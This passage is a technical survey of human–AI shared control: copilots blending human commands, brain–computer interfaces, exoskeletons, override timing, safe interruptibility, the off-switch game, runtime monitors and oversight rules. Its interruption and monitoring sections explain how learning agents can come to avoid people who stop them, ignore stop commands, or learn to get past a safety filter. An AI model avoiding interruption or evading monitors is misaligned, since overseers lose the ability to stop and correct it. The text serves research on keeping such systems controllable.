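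Here $s_t$ is what the agent's sensors report and $a^h_t$ is the action the person has asked for. The agent uses deep Q-learning to estimate the value $Q(\tilde s,a)$ of each action, and then chooses in three steps:

1. Subtract the value of the worst action from every estimate, which gives $Q'(\tilde s,a)$.
2. Keep the set $F$ of actions that are good enough.
3. Carry out the action in $F$ that is most similar to the person's.

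As formulas, with $f$ measuring similarity:

$$F=\{a: Q'(\tilde s,a)\ge(1-\alpha)\max_b Q'(\tilde s,b)\},\qquad a_t=\arg\max_{a\in F}f(a,a^h_t)$$

The tolerance $\alpha$ sets how poor an action the agent will accept. At $\alpha=0$, it accepts only the best action, so the person influences the outcome only by giving the agent information. At $\alpha=1$, it accepts any action and does exactly what the person asks.

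Reddy and colleagues tested the rule in Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a falling spacecraft to a landing site. Each action combines steering (left, right or none) with the main engine (on or off). For example, the player might steer left with the engine off while the craft is falling too fast.

| Action | Estimated value | Value above the worst |
|---|---|---|
| No steering, engine on | 100 | 80 |
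| Left, engine on | 90 | 70 |
| Right, engine on | 70 | 50 |
| Left, engine off (the player's choice) | 40 | 20 |
| No steering, engine off | 30 | 10 |
| Right, engine off | 20 | 0 |

With $\alpha=0.6$, an action must be at least 0.4 × 80 = 32 above the worst to pass. The three actions that fire the engine pass, and the agent picks "left, engine on" because it keeps the player's steering. With $\alpha=0$, the agent would fire the engine and ignore the steering. At $\alpha=0.75$ or higher, the player's action passes.

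The agent's action should stay close to what the person requested, because people control a moving machine by watching what their commands do. If the agent keeps overruling them, they lose that feedback and their input gets worse.

Under this rule, a fixed tolerance does not guarantee a fixed level of safety, because "good enough" depends on the worst action available. If steering right with the engine off were worth −400 instead of 20, the player's choice would be 440 above the worst and the threshold would be 200. The agent would then leave the engine off, even though the craft was falling just as fast.

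#### The 2018 trials

The agent could not see the landing site. Part of its reward was built-in penalties for speed and tilt, and the rest depended on whether the craft landed in the right place. It first practised without a pilot, then learned from games with its user. It updated its network only between games to avoid lag in the controls.

In one test, a simulated pilot knew the landing site but was slow to change its actions. Alone, it landed successfully in 15% of games and crashed in 75%. The agent alone succeeded in about 3%. Together they succeeded in 29% and crashed in 19%. Success also depended on which pilot the agent had trained with. An agent trained with the slow pilot never succeeded with a second pilot that only signalled the direction of the site, but an agent trained with that second pilot succeeded with it in 46% of games.

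Twelve people then played 30 games alone and 30 with the agent, at $\alpha=0.6$, in a version of the game with sturdier landing legs. They landed significantly more often with the agent and crashed significantly less often (p < .0001 for each). The teams succeeded more often than the agent alone, but they also crashed more often. Players found the agent somewhat inconsistent and thought it steadied the craft too much at the expense of descending.

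In a second trial, four people flew a real quadrotor. They had to land it on a pad with its camera pointing at one of four objects, and only the pilot knew which one. People rarely reached the pad without the agent's help but consistently did so with it (p < .01). Reddy and colleagues call this evidence mainly anecdotal because so few people took part.

The quadrotor trial also didn't test the part of the rule that balances the person and the agent. Reddy and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 when the person pressed a key and to 0 otherwise, so each command came entirely from one or the other. The two successfully took turns, with people typically turning the camera first and then letting the agent fly to the pad.

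### Later designs

A *residual* copilot adds a learned correction $\delta$ to the person's command:

$$a_t=a^h_t+\delta(s_t,a^h_t)$$

The agent receives the command before it chooses the correction, so it can avoid the mistake in the wheelchair example. If the person steers 5 degrees left of the pillar's centre, the agent can add another 5 degrees and clear the pillar on the side the person chose. A designer can also cap the correction to guarantee that the machine stays close to the command. However, with a cap of 3 degrees, the chair would steer at most 8 degrees left and still be on course to hit the pillar.

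As in Overcooked, a simulated partner usually stands in for the person during training. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) treats the choice of this simulated pilot as a central problem. It uses a nearest-neighbour pilot, which draws on what people did in the most similar recorded situations. The copilot trained with this pilot in simulation and then helped with delicate manipulation on a real robot. Earlier residual copilots had mostly been limited to simulation.

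*Diffusion* models, best known for generating images, offer another way to correct a command. They learn to turn random noise into realistic examples by removing the noise in small steps. *To the Noise and Back* (2023) applies the idea to shared autonomy. The program adds some noise to the person's command and then uses a model of good control to remove it:

$$a_k=\sqrt{c_k}\,a^h+\sqrt{1-c_k}\,\epsilon$$

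Here $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $c_k$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of noise steps $k$ grows. With little noise, a command to steer slightly left of the pillar becomes a safe command to pass on the left. Adding a lot of noise removes almost all of the request, so the resulting command could pass on either side. The amount of noise therefore works much like Reddy's tolerance. The model can represent two good options without averaging them, and it can learn from examples of good control instead of rewards.

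Removing noise step by step takes time, which is a drawback when the machine is moving. *SAPS* (2026) describes a later method, Flash-Back, which runs in real time by using a consistency model, a faster relative of diffusion.

Both approaches need some idea of what good control looks like. An agent can instead try to keep the person's options open, an approach that Du and colleagues call "assistance via empowerment". *Empowerment* measures how much a person's actions $a^h$ can influence the later state $s'$:

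$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(a^h)} I(a^h;s'\mid s)$$

where $I$ is the information that the action gives about the outcome, and the maximum is over ways of choosing actions. If every action has a certain result, this is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the person can reach. Suppose someone in a wheelchair faces four doors and can get through only one. Opening the other three raises their empowerment from 0 bits to 2, and the agent never has to guess which room they want.

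But the measure counts every reachable place equally, whether or not it is useful. It can also discourage finishing the task, because a craft that has landed can reach fewer places than one still in the air. An agent would therefore also need some reward for the task itself.

### Steering with brain signals

People who can't use a joystick may be able to steer with brain signals, but signals recorded from outside the skull are noisy, so an agent has a lot to correct. *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025) tested two assistants with four people, one paralysed from the waist down. Each person wore a cap of electrodes, and a neural network translated the signals into movement.

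In the first task, participants moved a cursor to one of eight targets and held it there for half a second. The cursor's copilot was a reinforcement learning policy trained for 1.2 million steps. According to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the copilot raised the target hit rate 2.1-fold for the unimpaired participants and 3.9-fold for the paralysed participant.

In the second task, participants used a robot arm to move four blocks to marked places. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that the paralysed participant took about six and a half minutes with the copilot and couldn't finish without it. This result is not evidence for reinforcement learning, because the arm's copilot combined a ready-made object detector with a simple distance rule. In most trials, when the person brought the arm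 within 2.54 centimetres of an available block or target, the arm picked up or put down the block automatically. This is also closer to taking turns than to mixing commands, since the person steers and the machine then grasps.

A simpler test with the same arm, moving one block to one target, gives a less flattering picture:

| Participant | Successes without copilot | Successes with copilot |
|---|---|---|
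| Paralysed | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Unimpaired, first | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Unimpaired, second | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Unimpaired, third | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

The review gives the paralysed participant's success rate in the four-block task as 93%, compared with 31% here for a single block. Both figures can be right because people could correct mistakes in the four-block task, while a single-block trial ended as soon as they put the block down. The participant attempted the four-block task only seven times, so 93% can't be a share of whole attempts. It is probably a share of blocks, since seven attempts involved 28 blocks and 26 of 28 is 93%.

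The copilots also need a usable signal. Two other people with paraplegia took part for one day, but their attempted leg movements didn't produce clear enough signals, and a third person with a spinal cord injury left for personal reasons. The results cover one of the four people with spinal cord injuries who tried the system.

### Exoskeletons trained with a simulated body

A powered exoskeleton shares control physically, because muscles and motors move the wearer's hip together. The wearer gives no separate command, so the controller has to respond to the movement itself. *Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation* (2024) showed that reinforcement learning could produce such a controller without practice on people. The device reduced the wearer's energy use by 24.3% for walking, 13.1% for running and 15.4% for climbing stairs.

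Two controllers from 2026 go further in treating the wearer as a partner who adapts. Yuan, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Co-Adaptive Hip Exoskeleton Control*, trained theirs, MARL-Exo, in two stages:

1. A simulated person with 304 muscle elements learns to walk without the device.
2. The person puts on the exoskeleton, and both policies continue to learn together.

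The exoskeleton's policy receives only 18 numbers: recent angles and speeds of the two hips, delayed by 40 milliseconds, and its own last three commands. Fifty times a second, it sets how hard each motor should push. It is rewarded mainly for lowering the estimated energy use of the hip muscles.

As in self-play, the two policies could develop behaviors that work only with each other. Yuan and colleagues varied the simulated person's height, strength, stride and speed, so the exoskeleton had a range of partners. The mechanics of walking probably also leave less room for such behaviors than a card game does.

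*Staged Multi-Agent Training for Human–Exoskeleton Co-Adaptation* (2026) describes their other controller, SMAT, which was trained in four stages in a simpler simulation. The same eight healthy adults tried both controllers on a treadmill after ten minutes of practice with each. The controllers were not retrained.

| | MARL-Exo | SMAT |
|---|---|---|
| Muscles in the simulated person | 304 | 26 |
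| Energy use compared with wearing the device unpowered | 18.3% lower | 19.7% lower |
| Energy use compared with no device | 7.4% lower (p = .24) | 9.1% lower (p < .01) |
| People who used less energy than with no device | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The size of the benefit depends heavily on the baseline. The exoskeleton weighs almost 6 kilograms, and wearing it switched off raised energy use by 13.1%, so most of the benefit only offset the burden of wearing the device. The comparison with the unpowered device shows that the learned assistance works, but the comparison with no device is more relevant to someone deciding whether to wear it. In that comparison, MARL-Exo's average advantage could be due to chance.

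The more detailed simulation brought no visible advantage either. Six of the eight people used less energy with SMAT than with MARL-Exo. This shows that a more realistic simulated partner need not produce better help, but the controllers differed in several ways, so it doesn't show that detail is useless.

About 98.5% of the estimated work exchanged between MARL-Exo's motors and the hip was in the direction the hip was already moving, so the motors rarely resisted the wearer's movement. Neither that figure nor the energy measurements show whether people felt in control of their own legs.

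### When help makes people feel less in control

The *sense of agency* is a person's feeling of being responsible for an action and its results. It can fall even when the results improve. Studies cited in *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* (Davis, Abbott and Stuart, 2025) suggest that people who lose this sense tend to be less motivated, take less responsibility and be less ready to deal with problems.

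Researchers measure it in two main ways. One is to ask participants, as Davis and colleagues did, how much they agree with statements about it. Their questionnaire had four statements, including "I was in control of the gripper" and "The gripper seemed to move on its own", each rated on a seven-point scale. They reversed the scores for negative statements and added all four to get a total between 4 and 28.

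The other is *intentional binding*. People tend to judge the time between an action and its effect as shorter when they feel they caused the effect. In a typical test, a person clicks on something, hears a tone a moment later and estimates the gap, so the researcher doesn't have to ask about control directly. *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* found that estimates grew gradually longer as automation increased, and that they changed along with people's own ratings of agency. The review *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* describes an experiment in which a computer helped people move a mouse pointer to a target. Binding persisted when the help was mild but weakened significantly when it was medium or high.

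Intentional binding may not be a suitable measure for every machine partner. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* found that binding reflected the sense of agency when two people acted together, but not when a person acted with a computer. Researchers studying a learned copilot should therefore also ask participants how much control they felt.

Davis and colleagues studied the timing of machine help. Twenty able-bodied people used a shoulder harness to control a virtual gripper, as they would a body-powered prosthetic hand. When an object began to slip, they had to close the gripper to stop it. In most rounds the machine helped to close it, starting between 0 and 600 milliseconds after the slip began, and people could feel its action through the harness. The machine added a preset movement to the person's own and did not learn.

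Immediate help reduced the slip most, by 25 centimetres on average. Help after 500 milliseconds reduced it by only 2.5 centimetres, and help after 600 milliseconds made no reliable difference. People's sense of agency was lower with any help than with none, but it fell least when help arrived after 400 or 500 milliseconds, close to their typical reaction time of 380 milliseconds.

So a faster agent can be more useful and still feel worse to use. Delaying help on purpose may be reasonable in a prosthesis, because a person who dislikes the device may stop wearing it and lose its benefit. It would be a poor choice for preventing a car crash. The delay also has to suit the individual, since agency was highest when help came near each person's own reaction time.

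People did not reliably judge the value of the help. They believed that it improved their performance even at 600 milliseconds. Some liked early help because it made the task easier, while others disliked losing control. An adjustable setting such as Reddy's tolerance would let each person choose, but the 2018 trials fixed it in advance, so they did not test whether people choose well.

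## Stopping, overriding and limiting the agent

A person who shares control of a machine continuously, as in blending, influences every movement. In many other systems the person is *on the loop*, meaning that they watch and can intervene but do not approve each action. They intervene with an *override*, a command that replaces or stops the agent's action.

It is natural to think that an operator who can stop an agent controls it. That follows only if four things are true:

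1. The operator notices the problem in time.
2. The operator can tell that the agent is wrong.
3. The command takes effect before the harm occurs.
4. Training has not taught the agent to work around interruption.

### How far the machine gets first

An operator who has to spot a problem, decide what to do and press a button needs much longer than the quarter of a second it takes to react to a simple signal, perhaps 1.5 seconds if they are paying attention. Drivers who have to take over from an automated car take about 2.7 seconds on average. Multiplying speed by time gives the distance each machine covers before anyone has done anything:

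| Time to respond | Robot arm at 1 m/s | Drone at 15 m/s | Car at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 0.25 m | 3.8 m | 6.9 m |
| 1.5 s | 1.5 m | 22.5 m | 42 m |
| 2.7 s | 2.7 m | 40.5 m | 75 m |

After the person responds, the machine still has to stop. A car travelling at 100 km/h needs 55 metres to stop when it brakes hard, at 7 m/s², so even an attentive driver who responds in 1.5 seconds travels about 97 metres in total. An agent that acts ten times a second takes 15 more actions during that response time.

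Slow failures allow more time, but people can miss them altogether. The Royal Majesty ran aground even though its crew had many hours to notice that the ship was off course.

### Why a supervisor is badly placed to take over

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process control, explained the difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to monitor the system and deal with what it can't handle. That arrangement undermines the operator in several ways:

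- Manual skills fade without practice, and the moments that call for them are the difficult ones.
- An operator who has been controlling a process knows its recent history and what it is likely to do next. One who has been watching has to work this out after taking over.
- Even motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it.
- If the computer decides faster than a person can, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them.

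Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs help, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Driving provides the most measurements. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies to get the 2.7-second average takeover time. Drivers responded more slowly if they were holding a device or looking at something else. They responded faster if they had already done one takeover in the experiment, or if the car alerted them with sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal.

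Takeover times vary widely. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, drivers who faced no emergency needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after taking over.

These figures probably understate how long a human supervisor would need to take over from a learned agent. In most takeover experiments, the car alerts the driver to take over, and the response time is measured from that alert. A trained network may continue to act as usual in an unfamiliar situation without giving an alert, so the supervisor must first notice the problem.

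Regular practice helps people keep their skills, and monitoring manually for short periods can help them notice failures, as it did in the flight simulator. Neither makes people react much faster.

### Recognising a mistake

Even an operator who watches closely may misjudge the agent's actions. During AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, expert commentators at first suspected that one of the program's best moves was a mistake. Hanabi players were also poor judges of how well their partner played. Operators who override every surprising action will cancel some of the agent's best ones, but they will let some errors through if they learn to tolerate surprises.

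People have an advantage when the agent lacks context. *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (Islam, Das and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an airport security system that classifies rapid movement at night as an intruder. A human operator might recognise it as a routine police patrol.

In one simulator, five drones defend an airport against an enemy drone, and an operator can take control of any of them. People working with trained agents did better than either people or agents alone. Correcting the trained agents also took less mental effort than controlling all the drones directly. Controlling five drones at once is very demanding, though, so supervising them may still be hard.

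### Getting the command through

An override should bypass the policy. If the stop button is just another input to the network, the machine stops only if the network has learned to respond to it.

The methods that help a slow agent keep up can also delay a stop. An agent with a six-step delay has six actions waiting when the operator presses the stop button, and an agent that runs six staggered copies of its model has several more still being computed. The override has to cancel all of them.

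The designer must also decide what the machine does when a person stops it. A robot arm can usually freeze, but a drone that cuts its motors falls, and a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new hazard. The override should trigger an action that is safe for that machine, such as hovering or pulling over.

### What interruption can teach an agent

Suppose a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or earn a larger reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, someone has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in, so it earns nothing for that trip. The robot may therefore learn to stay inside. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives this example and looks for ways to make agents learn the original task as if nobody would ever interrupt them again.

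Their approach is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy. While the operator is interrupting, the agent follows a separate policy, $\pi_{\text{stop}}$, which might make it halt or back away from a cliff. The agent's behaviour is then a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{int}}(a\mid s)=\theta_t I(s)\,\pi_{\text{stop}}(a\mid s)+\big(1-\theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a\mid s)$$

Here $I(s)$ is 1 if the operator calls for an interruption in state $s$ and 0 otherwise, and $\theta_t$ is the probability that the agent obeys. The policy $\pi$ is *safely interruptible* if, for every possible $I$ and $\pi_{\text{stop}}$, some sequence of $\theta_t$ rising to 1 gives

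$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big[V_*(h_t)-V_\pi(h_t)\big]=0$$

$h_t$ is the agent's history, interruptions included. $V_*$ is the reward that the best possible policy would collect from that point with no further interruptions, and $V_\pi$ is what the agent's own policy would collect. In words: however often people have interrupted the agent, it ends up doing the task as well as if they never had. (A weaker version requires only that the gap vanish on average over time.)

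#### Q-learning and Sarsa

Whether an agent has this property depends on a small detail of how it learns. The Q-learning update, slightly rearranged, is

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

Sarsa, another classic method, uses

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{\text{next}})\Big]$$

where $a_{\text{next}}$ is the action the agent actually takes next. Q-learning assumes that the agent will make the best available choice in the next state. Sarsa uses what really happens there, including any action the operator forces on it.

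Take a robot that delivers parts. A long route earns 8 points. A short route passes a workbench, where the robot can continue, for 10 points, or stop, for 0. With $\gamma=0.9$ and nobody interfering, the short route is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the robot prefers it. Now the person at the bench starts stopping the robot. With $\alpha=0.1$, the first stop changes the short route's value as follows:

- Q-learning: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 10) = 9.0
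- Sarsa: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 0) = 8.1

| | Q-learning's value for the short route | Sarsa's value for the short route |
|---|---|---|
| Before any stop | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| After one stop | 9.0 | 8.1 |
| After two stops in a row | 9.0 | 7.3 |

After two stops, the Sarsa robot prefers the long route, which keeps it away from the person with the button. In the long run, it will avoid the bench if the person stops it on more than one visit in nine.

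Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under standard conditions and that Sarsa is not. They also developed Safe-Sarsa, a safely interruptible variant. Sarsa's update uses the agent's next action, $a_{\text{next}}$, which Safe-Sarsa replaces with an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even if the operator forced a different one.

Q-learning keeps the property only if its records show that the robot performed the action "stop" whenever it was stopped. If they show instead that it chose "continue" and earned nothing, the stops lower the estimated value of continuing. With a stop on half the robot's visits, that value falls to 5 and the value of the short route to 4.5, so the Q-learning robot avoids the bench too.

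An agent that ignores interruptions also doesn't learn from them. The Q-learning robot will keep trying to go past the bench however often the person stops it. If the person has a good reason for stopping it, such as needing the space, the designer has to build that reason into the reward.

#### Several agents

Interrupting one agent can change what another learns. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars learn to drive fast and keep their distance. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is close. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely. Adam can still brake, but he is afraid to, even when there is snow on the road.

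With several learners, the best policy for each depends on the others, so El Mhamdi and colleagues replaced the requirement of optimal behaviour with two others. The agents must keep trying every action in every state, and interruptions must not affect what an agent learns from a given step:

$$P(Q_{t+1}\mid Q_t,s_t,a_t,\theta)=P(Q_{t+1}\mid Q_t,s_t,a_t)$$

Q-learners meet these requirements if they see everyone's actions, because they can then attribute a bad result to the action another agent was forced to take, but not if they see only their own actions. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and score a point if they match. The second agent has come to prefer 1 but picks at random 10% of the time, so it plays 0 in 5% of rounds. If an operator then forces it to play 1 nine times out of ten, it plays 0 in only 0.5% of rounds, and the first agent sees only that playing 0 now almost never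 scores.

The remedy is to tell every agent when an interruption occurs and to discard the interrupted steps from the training data. This works if the decision to interrupt depends only on the current situation. If the operator interrupts only when an action has led to a particular place, discarding those steps would teach the agents that the action never leads there.

Even when both requirements hold, interruptions can make agents practise some situations more than others. If several conventions would work equally well, this uneven practice can make the team more likely to adopt one of them.

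#### What the proofs leave out

Because $\theta_t$ must rise only gradually to 1, a learning agent must sometimes ignore the button. Otherwise it might never explore the places where people always stop it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that the schedule $\theta_t=1-c/\log t$, with $c$ at most 1, is sufficient. If $c=1$, the agent still ignores about 7% of stop commands after a million steps. Whether it ignores the button is decided independently at each step, so an operator who then holds the button down for five steps has only about a two-in-a-million chance of being ignored throughout. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that the slow schedule guards against an operator who interrupts at every step, and that a faster one should be enough in practice. A physical emergency stop should still work every time, even if the agent learns less as a result.

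The proofs for Q-learning also assume a table of values. A neural network generalises from one state to another, so it may fit too closely to the states that interruptions push the agent into. El Mhamdi and colleagues left this problem for later work. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that adjust the policy directly, the kind used to train Carroll's kitchen agents, can be made safe.

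Islam's agents learned partly from *n-step returns*, a small addition to Q-learning that adds up the rewards from several steps in a row before considering the best next action. If an operator intervenes during those steps, the sum includes the consequences, so the proof for Q-learning doesn't cover this method. The operator's influence on learning was deliberate because the agents were meant to learn from people's corrections, and they learned faster that way. A designer may want an agent to learn the better action from an override without learning to avoid the person who gave it, but the agent can learn both from the same data.

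An agent that has finished learning avoids most of these problems. The designer can train it undisturbed, freeze the network and add the override afterwards. The risk returns if the agent keeps learning after deployment, as the robot arm that shared a tray with its human partner did. It might also return with an agent like CooT, which has frozen weights but adapts to a record of recent games that could include interruptions.

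### A reason to leave the switch alone

Safe interruptibility makes an agent indifferent to interruption. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a way to give an agent a positive incentive to allow it. Their robot is uncertain how much a person would value a proposed action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide.

Suppose the action is worth 10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows the true value and blocks the action when it is bad, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. In general, with $U$ for the action's value,

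$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\ \ge\ \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

so a robot that cares only about the person's interests never loses by leaving the switch to a person who always judges correctly.

The main objection is that the incentive depends on the robot's doubt and the person's judgement. A robot that is sure the action is good expects to gain nothing by waiting, even if it is wrong. If the person makes the wrong choice 40% of the time, waiting is worth only 2, the same as acting at once, and if the person errs more often, the robot does better to ignore them. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has no such doubt, because it maximises the reward its designer specified. The game also lets the robot wait for an answer, which an agent in a moving car often has no time to do.

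### Runtime assurance

For hazards that designers can define in advance, a machine can do the supervising. *Runtime assurance* adds a separate, simpler monitor that takes over when the learned policy nears a safety limit. It has four parts:

1. A monitor tracks the machine's position and speed, and those of anything it might hit.
2. A boundary marks the last point at which a safe response is still possible, allowing for delays.
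3. A backup controller, simple enough for engineers to verify, takes over at the boundary. It may brake, climb or hold position.
4. A rule for returning control gives the machine back to the policy once it is well inside the boundary. Without that extra margin, control could flick back and forth.

The monitor only has to check whether the backup could still prevent an accident, which does not require interpreting the policy or evaluating its plan.

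Limits on industrial robots show how to calculate a boundary. Under *speed and separation monitoring*, a method set out in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 (2016), sensors track how close people are, and the robot must stop before anyone can reach it. The minimum distance is

$$S=v_h(T_r+T_s)+v_rT_r+B+C+Z$$

$v_h$ is the person's speed towards the robot, which the specification sets at 1.6 m/s if the system does not measure it, and $v_r$ is the robot's speed towards the person. $T_r$ is the system's reaction time, $T_s$ is the time the robot takes to stop, and $B$ is how far it moves while braking. $C$ allows for a person reaching into the area before the sensors detect them, and $Z$ covers measurement error.

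Suppose the robot moves at 1 m/s and takes 0.3 seconds to stop, and $C$ and $Z$ add up to 0.2 metres. The table compares a monitor that reacts in 0.1 seconds with a person who needs 1.5 seconds to press a button.

| | Automatic monitor | Person with a button |
|---|---|---|
| Person's approach | 0.64 m | 2.88 m |
| Robot's movement before braking | 0.10 m | 1.50 m |
| Braking distance | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
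| Reach and measurement error | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Minimum separation | 1.09 m | 4.73 m |

When the person moves away, the robot can start again automatically. It can also slow down as someone approaches, which shortens the distance it has to keep.

The guarantee depends on assumptions that can fail. Someone who runs at the robot moves faster than the assumed 1.6 m/s, and a sensor may not detect a person behind a shelf. The boundary can also prevent collaboration, since a robot that stops whenever a person comes within a metre cannot hand them a tool. The same specification therefore offers another method, which permits contact but limits its force and pressure.

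An agent that learns while being monitored may find the monitor's weaknesses. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) trained a filter to block the actions a human overseer would have blocked, but in one game the agent learned to get past it. This is a good reason to base the monitor on measured distances and speeds where possible, rather than on another trained network.

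Runtime assurance also can't catch a mistake that has no measurable boundary. It can keep a robot from hitting a colleague, but a person still has to notice when the robot is assembling the wrong product.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires designers to build "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

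The article therefore covers the operator's judgement as well as the stop button. It sets no limit on response time but requires oversight to suit the system's risks and autonomy. A supervisor who takes three seconds to intervene might be quick enough for a slow warehouse cart but not for a fast robot arm.

In December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply to AI used as a safety component in products such as machinery. The Act originally set August 2027 as the start date for such AI, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as August 2028. For uses that the Act lists separately, such as safety components in electricity supply, the original date was August 2026 and the Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027. Whether the article already applies to these uses depends on whether the postponement took effect. The Act mostly leaves cars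 and aircraft to their own safety laws, and it exempts military systems.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Operators must have an interface that is easy to understand, clear feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its operators intended must end the engagement or request further input. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

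Weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks are exempt from the senior review if an operator supervises them and they target equipment, not people. But a supervisor has the least time to intervene in these situations.

A Defense Department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The directive's wording is looser, because "appropriate levels" of judgement need not mean approving each strike. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has never had a clear definition.

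The department first issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum on June 5, 2026, ordered another update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The 90-day deadline passed in early September, so a new version may change the requirements described here.

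Congress may also write some of them into law. A defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would require autonomous weapons to allow supervision, include a way to intervene or end an operation, and have a fail-safe for manual control. The weapons would also have to give operators adequate monitoring data and keep records of how they selected targets, and the department would have to log failures and near misses. The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. It would require a working override but would not ensure that operators have time to use it.

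## What aircraft, power grids and commercial games have required

Learned agents have flown fighter aircraft, managed simulated power grids and joined people's teams in a commercial video game. Almost all of this is still trial work, in which developers choose the conditions and watch the results, rather than routine service, where ordinary users rely on a system for its normal purpose.

| Case | What reinforcement learning trains | What the person does | How the agent shows its intent | Who can override | Evidence so far | Status |
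|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A (modified F-16) | Manoeuvres in a dogfight | Monitors from the cockpit | Displays tested in virtual reality | Safety pilot | Simulation, then live flights | Trial |
| Standard F-16, 2026 | Not disclosed | Monitors from the cockpit | Not disclosed | Pilot, with a switch | Earlier X-62A flights | Trial |
| Gripen E | Apparently tactical decisions | Not disclosed for the 2026 flights | An earlier agent told the pilot when to fire | Not disclosed for the 2026 flights | Simulation, then live flights | Trial |
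| European civil aviation | Not covered by the 2024 guidance | Depends on the level | Explanations suited to the user and the time available | Depends on the level | Set by the guidance | Guidance for approval |
| Power grids | Changes to how the network is connected | Decides, or responds to alarms | Recommendations and alarms | Operator | Contests in simulation | Research |
| Honor of Kings | Movement and fighting | Plays on the same team | Map signals, in a related system | Nobody | Matches with people | Trial; related agents have been public opponents |
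| Airport drones | Steering | Flies the drones or corrects them | Positions on a live map | Operator | Simulation with 11 people | Research |

### Combat aircraft

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019. It aims to have an agent fly dogfights, in which pilots are close enough to see each other, while the person in the cockpit manages the wider battle. In simulated F-16 fights in 2020, agents from several teams competed and the winner beat an experienced pilot, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

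DARPA's ACE programme started with dogfights because human pilots also have to master those manoeuvres before more complicated missions. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes an entrant that used a hierarchy, as some kitchen agents do. Its designers trained separate policies for different parts of a fight, and the agent switched between them as the fight developed. Existing autopilots follow fixed rules instead, partly because people do not trust learned ones.

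In December 2022, four teams flew their agents on the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. The opponents and weapons were simulated, and a safety pilot was on board to take control if needed. The programme's manager said there were no major problems but some differences from the simulations.

The X-62A later flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot, including nose-to-nose, during a programme of 21 test flights (DefenseScoop, 2024). Engineers wrote safety rules into the agents' software and sometimes changed the flight software within a day (Breaking Defense, 2024). Officials cited national security in declining to say how often the agent won, so outsiders cannot judge how well it fought.

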